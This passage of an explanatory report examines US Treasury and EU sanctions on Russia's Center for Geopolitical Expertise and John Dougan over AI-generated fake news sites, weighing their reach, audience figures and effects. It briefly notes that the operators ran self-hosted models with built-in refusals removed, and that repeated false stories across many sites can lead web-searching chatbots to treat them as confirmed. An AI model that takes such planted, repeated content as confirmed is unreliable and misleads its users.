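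To test persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed them to American adults and analyzed responses from 880. Each participant rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website, both on five-point scales. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above a baseline measure. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

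AI therefore let the operators produce many more articles without making each one more persuasive or detectably less persuasive. This supports Treasury's claim about speed, although the study covers a period before CGE's server existed and before most of the 2024 campaign. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out other changes at the site at the same time, such as in its staffing.

The researchers think the AI articles served mostly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper. The stories that spread widely were a small number of carefully made fabrications, such as the false claim, repeated by members of Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought two luxury yachts. Recorded Future found the same pattern in 2025. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the operation's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

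### How many people saw the material?

NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the Post that the network's views had grown from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million by October. She said the new server had greatly increased the network's output.

The second figure is a running total since September 2023, and the first presumably is too. If so, the network gained about 26 million views in the five months after May, or roughly 5 million a month. It had averaged between 4 and 5 million a month before May, so the increase was modest for a period that included the new server and the most intense part of a presidential campaign. A single popular video like the Walz one could account for most of a month's views.

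The count covers posts, articles and videos by Dougan and some of his Russian associates, whether or not they used AI, so it does not measure the audience for AI content. It also does not give the number of people reached. One person can account for many views, and some viewers will have been bots, foreigners or people checking whether a story was true.

Even an exact count of the American voters who saw the material would not show how many changed their vote. Many people who watch a false video about a candidate already oppose that candidate, and others do not believe it. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare the votes of people who saw the material with those of similar people who did not. Wack and colleagues made a similar comparison for opinions on Ukraine, but they gave participants the articles and asked for their views immediately afterwards. Their results do not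 show how many voters would have come across such an article on their own, or whether it would still have influenced them on election day.

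## How did others respond, and what changed?

Russia denied the accusations, the EU sanctioned CGE and later Dougan, and the network of fake news sites kept growing. The second Trump administration kept the sanctions but cut back the government's tracking of foreign influence.

### The replies

Russia's embassy in Washington rejected the December accusations on the day Treasury made them. Klepper first reported that neither country had answered, but a later version in SecurityWeek quotes an email from the embassy. Free Malaysia Today's *US imposes sanctions on Iran, Russia over election interference* (2025) includes a longer statement to Reuters, in which an embassy spokesman called all talk of Russian machinations "malicious slander" invented for political struggles inside the United States. He is not quoted on CGE, the server or the GRU's money.

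Iran's mission to the United Nations did not immediately reply to Reuters. Korovin, Dugin and Dougan had denied the Washington Post's story in October, but they do not seem to have responded publicly to the sanctions.

Moscow had reacted more sharply in September, when the targets included RT's editor-in-chief. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called those sanctions an "information campaign" prepared long in advance for the last stage of the U.S. election. She also promised a response that would make "everyone shudder", according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says RT Sanctions Part of Pre-Election 'Information Campaign'* (2024).

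### Too late, and too low down?

The December sanctions came eight weeks after the vote, too late to protect voters in that election. But intelligence officials did not need OFAC to warn voters. They had publicly blamed Russia for the fake Walz video within a week of its appearance in October.

Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, supported the sanctions and argued that the United States had to punish interference now to deter it in later elections. His colleague Max Lesser said in FDD's *'Sought to Divide the American People'* (2025) that the sanctions sent a strong message but probably would not "stem the tide", because the targets were only conduits for the governments they served. Both wanted Treasury to consider the people higher up who order or pay for such operations.

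The immediate economic damage was probably small. Lokmat Times' *US imposes sanctions on Russian, Iranian entities* (2025), which drew on the Washington Post, described the targets as minor and reported that major economic effects were unlikely. A blocking order does the most damage when the target has dollars, American customers or U.S. real estate, and Treasury did not identify any U.S. property belonging to CGE or Korovin.

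Sanctioning more senior targets might not have worked better. OFAC had blocked the GRU years earlier, but according to Treasury, the GRU still went on to pay for an AI server. Sanctions on individual officers might affect them more, especially if they travel or keep money abroad. The GRU officer who allegedly directed Korovin was an obvious candidate, but OFAC neither named nor listed him in December.

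Ari Ben Am, also at FDD, saw some value in exposing CDPC, until then a little-known organisation, because he thought it showed how well U.S. intelligence had penetrated the Revolutionary Guards.

### Why Dougan is not on the U.S. list

Ben Am also named Dougan, whom Treasury had left out, saying that CGE and Dougan, "an American citizen", had together directed Russia's most effective operations against the U.S. election.

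Dougan cannot be listed under Order 13848 because he is a U.S. citizen and the order covers only foreign persons. The EU describes him as both American and Russian, but a second nationality would not ordinarily make him eligible, since a U.S. citizen counts as a U.S. person wherever he lives.

Citizenship does not fully explain his absence, though. Order 14024, which OFAC used against CGE and Korovin on the same day, is not limited to foreigners. Under its wording, OFAC could list an American for acting on behalf of the Russian government. The cyber order was not limited to foreigners in December 2024 either.

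Treasury has not explained its choice. It may have wanted to avoid a court fight over freezing a citizen's property without a trial, or prosecutors may have preferred to keep the option of a criminal case. The ban on dealings with CGE already applies to Dougan. If he has taken money from the centre or worked for it since 31 December 2024, he has broken U.S. sanctions law, but American authorities cannot easily enforce that law against him in Moscow.

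Researchers describe Dougan, rather than Korovin, as the person who ran the websites, but a bank or web host that searches the SDN List for Dougan's name will not find it.

The U.S.-based facilitators are even harder to screen for because Treasury did not name them. Klepper reported that CGE had paid U.S. web companies to create pro-Russian content. He may have meant these facilitators, although Treasury said they maintained the server and the websites.

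### What the EU did differently

The EU listed CGE on 15 July 2025, about six months after OFAC. It used sanctions created in October 2024 to counter Russia's "destabilising activities" abroad, including those unrelated to elections. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) announced the decision in *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), which accused CGE of running disinformation campaigns against Ukrainian interests, discrediting Western politicians and influencing Western elections, but did not mention AI.

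The same package included two organisations that Yevgeny Prigozhin had created, the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the BRICS Journalists Association. The EU therefore acted against both Dugin's circle and what remained of Prigozhin's network, the two groups that the French agency VIGINUM had connected to Storm-1516 two months earlier.

The Council of the European Union sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025. Its *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) says that he is publicly accused of operating the CopyCop websites, which spread fabricated stories and "AI-generated deepfake content". It adds that reports link him to the GRU and CGE and suggest that he receives Russian support and direction. The legal ground for the sanctions is his role in "information manipulation and interference" that serves Russian policy. As in the American case, the use of AI is described but is not the legal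 ground.

The EU could list Dougan because these sanctions have no equivalent of the foreign-person limit. The December decision even covers an EU national, the French businessman Xavier Moreau, whom the Council accused of spreading Russian propaganda. It also lists three officers of Unit 29155, the GRU unit that the Post had connected to CGE, but for cyberattacks, mainly on Ukraine, not for involvement with fake news sites.

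The EU listing freezes Dougan's assets in the EU, bars him from entering and prohibits anyone there from providing him with funds. It adds little to the evidence, because the Council relied on what "Western authorities and independent investigative sources" had already reported. OpenSanctions, a database that combines many countries' sanctions lists, cited only EU and French sources in its December 2025 record on Dougan, so the United States had apparently still not listed him.

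### The network kept growing

Recorded Future counted at least 300 new websites between January and September 2025, three times the minimum Treasury had given for the whole network in 2024. At least 141 posed as French news outlets and 94 targeted Germany, which held a federal election that February. The operators also started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which is easy to do with AI.

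Thirty-five of the new sites targeted Americans, and all 35 were registered on 29 January 2025, four weeks after the sanctions. Most used Cloudflare, an American company whose service hides where a website is hosted. Recorded Future traced them to a server address owned by Akamai, another American company. At least two U.S. companies appear to have been serving a network that CGE allegedly helped to run, months after OFAC had barred U.S. companies from serving CGE.

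That does not mean the companies broke the law. The ban covers services to CGE, and the customer may have been Dougan, whom OFAC has not blocked, or someone using a false name. For the French sites alone, the operators used at least 43 throwaway email addresses from Gmail and two other providers.

### What sanctions can and cannot reach

| Part of the operation | Can U.S. sanctions reach it? |
|---|---|
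| Payments from CGE | Yes, if they pass through a U.S. bank or a foreign bank that follows the SDN List. A transfer between two Russian accounts is out of reach |
| Hosting, email and site protection from U.S. companies | Yes in law, but the company has to recognise the customer |
| Helpers in the United States | OFAC cannot list Americans under Order 13848, but it can penalise them for dealing with CGE |
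| Servers in Russia | Only if they depend on services from companies that comply with the sanctions |
| An AI model that the operators have already downloaded | No |

Sanctions barely affect several of the most important parts of the operation. According to the Post's documents, the GRU officer paid Dougan through a Russian bank account. Recorded Future found a Russian server that almost certainly hosts several of Dougan's personal projects. In March 2025, one of them had a login page for software for chatting with self-hosted models. OFAC could make it harder for the operators to pay for a replacement server abroad, but it cannot switch off a model they already have.

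Running their own model seems to lower the quality of the operators' articles. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's built-in refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Text left on the sites shows the operators struggling to get articles in the format they wanted. One leftover passage was a chatbot reply saying that the source text was unclear and more context was needed. The sanctions did not cause this handicap. Dougan's sites were having trouble with Western AI systems in spring 2024, long before OFAC acted.

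### The case for sanctions anyway

The network kept growing, so the sanctions did not stop it. They may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many sites the operators would have built without them.

The number of sites is also a poor measure of the operation's strength. A web address costs little, and AI can fill it with rewritten news. Some of the new addresses were mirrors, copies that keep a site's content online if a company takes the original down. An operator who expects to lose sites will register more, so pressure on the network could raise the count. The count also depends on how hard researchers look. In 2025, for example, Recorded Future discovered a website for a fake French royalist party that dated from August 2024.

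A fairer test would compare CGE's payments to Dougan before and after 31 December 2024. The data hackers took from his devices might allow this comparison if they include enough financial records.

Other evidence suggests that the sanctions had a limited effect. Recorded Future found only "marginal improvements" in the network's methods, so the sanctions had not forced the operators to work very differently. It still rated the network's impact as significant compared with other Russian operations, because the network's false stories regularly spread across several social media platforms.

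The best argument for the sanctions is that they gave other people grounds to act. A designation is an official accusation with legal consequences, so a bank's compliance department will take it more seriously than a newspaper article.

Another reason Recorded Future gives for public exposure is that chatbots that search the web may find the same false story on several of the network's sites and treat it as confirmed. Published corrections give the chatbots something else to find, and companies can exclude sites that researchers have identified. Treasury's release was little help in excluding sites because it did not identify any, but Recorded Future, which sells this kind of tracking, published long lists of them.

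The EU's reference to reports from "Western authorities" suggests that the sanctions may also have helped allies to act. VIGINUM's May 2025 report probably mattered at least as much for the listing of CGE, since it came from an EU government only ten weeks earlier.

### U.S. policy since January 2025

President Trump, who signed the election order in 2018, has kept it in force in his second term. He renewed the national emergency it declared on 29 August 2025 and 31 August 2026, each time for a year.

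The two notices differ in one respect. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Foreign Interference* (2025) repeats the original order's statement that there was no evidence of a foreign power altering the outcome or vote count of a U.S. election. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026) leaves out that statement without explanation.

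The omission followed a televised address in July 2026 in which Trump warned that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* points out that he gave no evidence of disrupted elections or miscounted ballots, and that the Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquired voter rolls. The change of wording does not affect OFAC's powers, which come from the order itself.

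CGE and Korovin were still under sanctions in May 2026. Copies of their entries from that month, *INTERNATIONAL NON-PROFIT FOUNDATION CENTER FOR GEOPOLITICAL EXPERTISE SDN* and *KOROVIN, Valery Mikhaylovich SDN*, show the same legal authorities that OFAC cited in 2024.

In June 2025, Trump limited the cyber sanctions to foreigners. The White House said in a fact sheet that this would prevent their misuse against domestic political opponents, and that the order clarified that they do not apply to "election-related activities". CGE's entry still included the cyber sanctions after the change. Neither provision gave an obvious reason to remove CGE's listing, because CGE is foreign and OFAC had cited its link to the GRU under the cyber order, not its election work. Trump renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

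The administration made much larger changes to the offices that watch for foreign influence. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of political abuse. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, accusing the office of censoring Americans.

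That objection is weaker against sanctions like those on CGE, because OFAC did not ask anyone to remove an American's posts and its rules leave Americans free to read what CGE publishes. This may partly explain why the sanctions outlasted the offices. But OFAC can list a group under the election order only if someone has connected the group's conduct to a foreign government, and fewer people in the U.S. government now do that work.

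### The 2026 midterms

Two days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, CNN reported that U.S. intelligence officials were tracking "familiar efforts" by Russia, China and Iran to influence voters. Nearly a dozen election security experts told CNN that cuts to federal programmes had made it harder to pass such information to the officials who run elections. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes CNN's conclusion that these channels were at their weakest since 2016. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that the country's defences could keep pace with foreign threats.

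The Council on Foreign Relations article warned that AI could make foreign influence operations easier to run and more effective. It also acknowledged that it is notoriously hard to tell whether any such operation has ever swayed an election.

The midterms also started a new round of the reviews that Order 13848 requires. The intelligence assessment is due by 18 December 2026, and the report on any material effects by about 1 February 2027.
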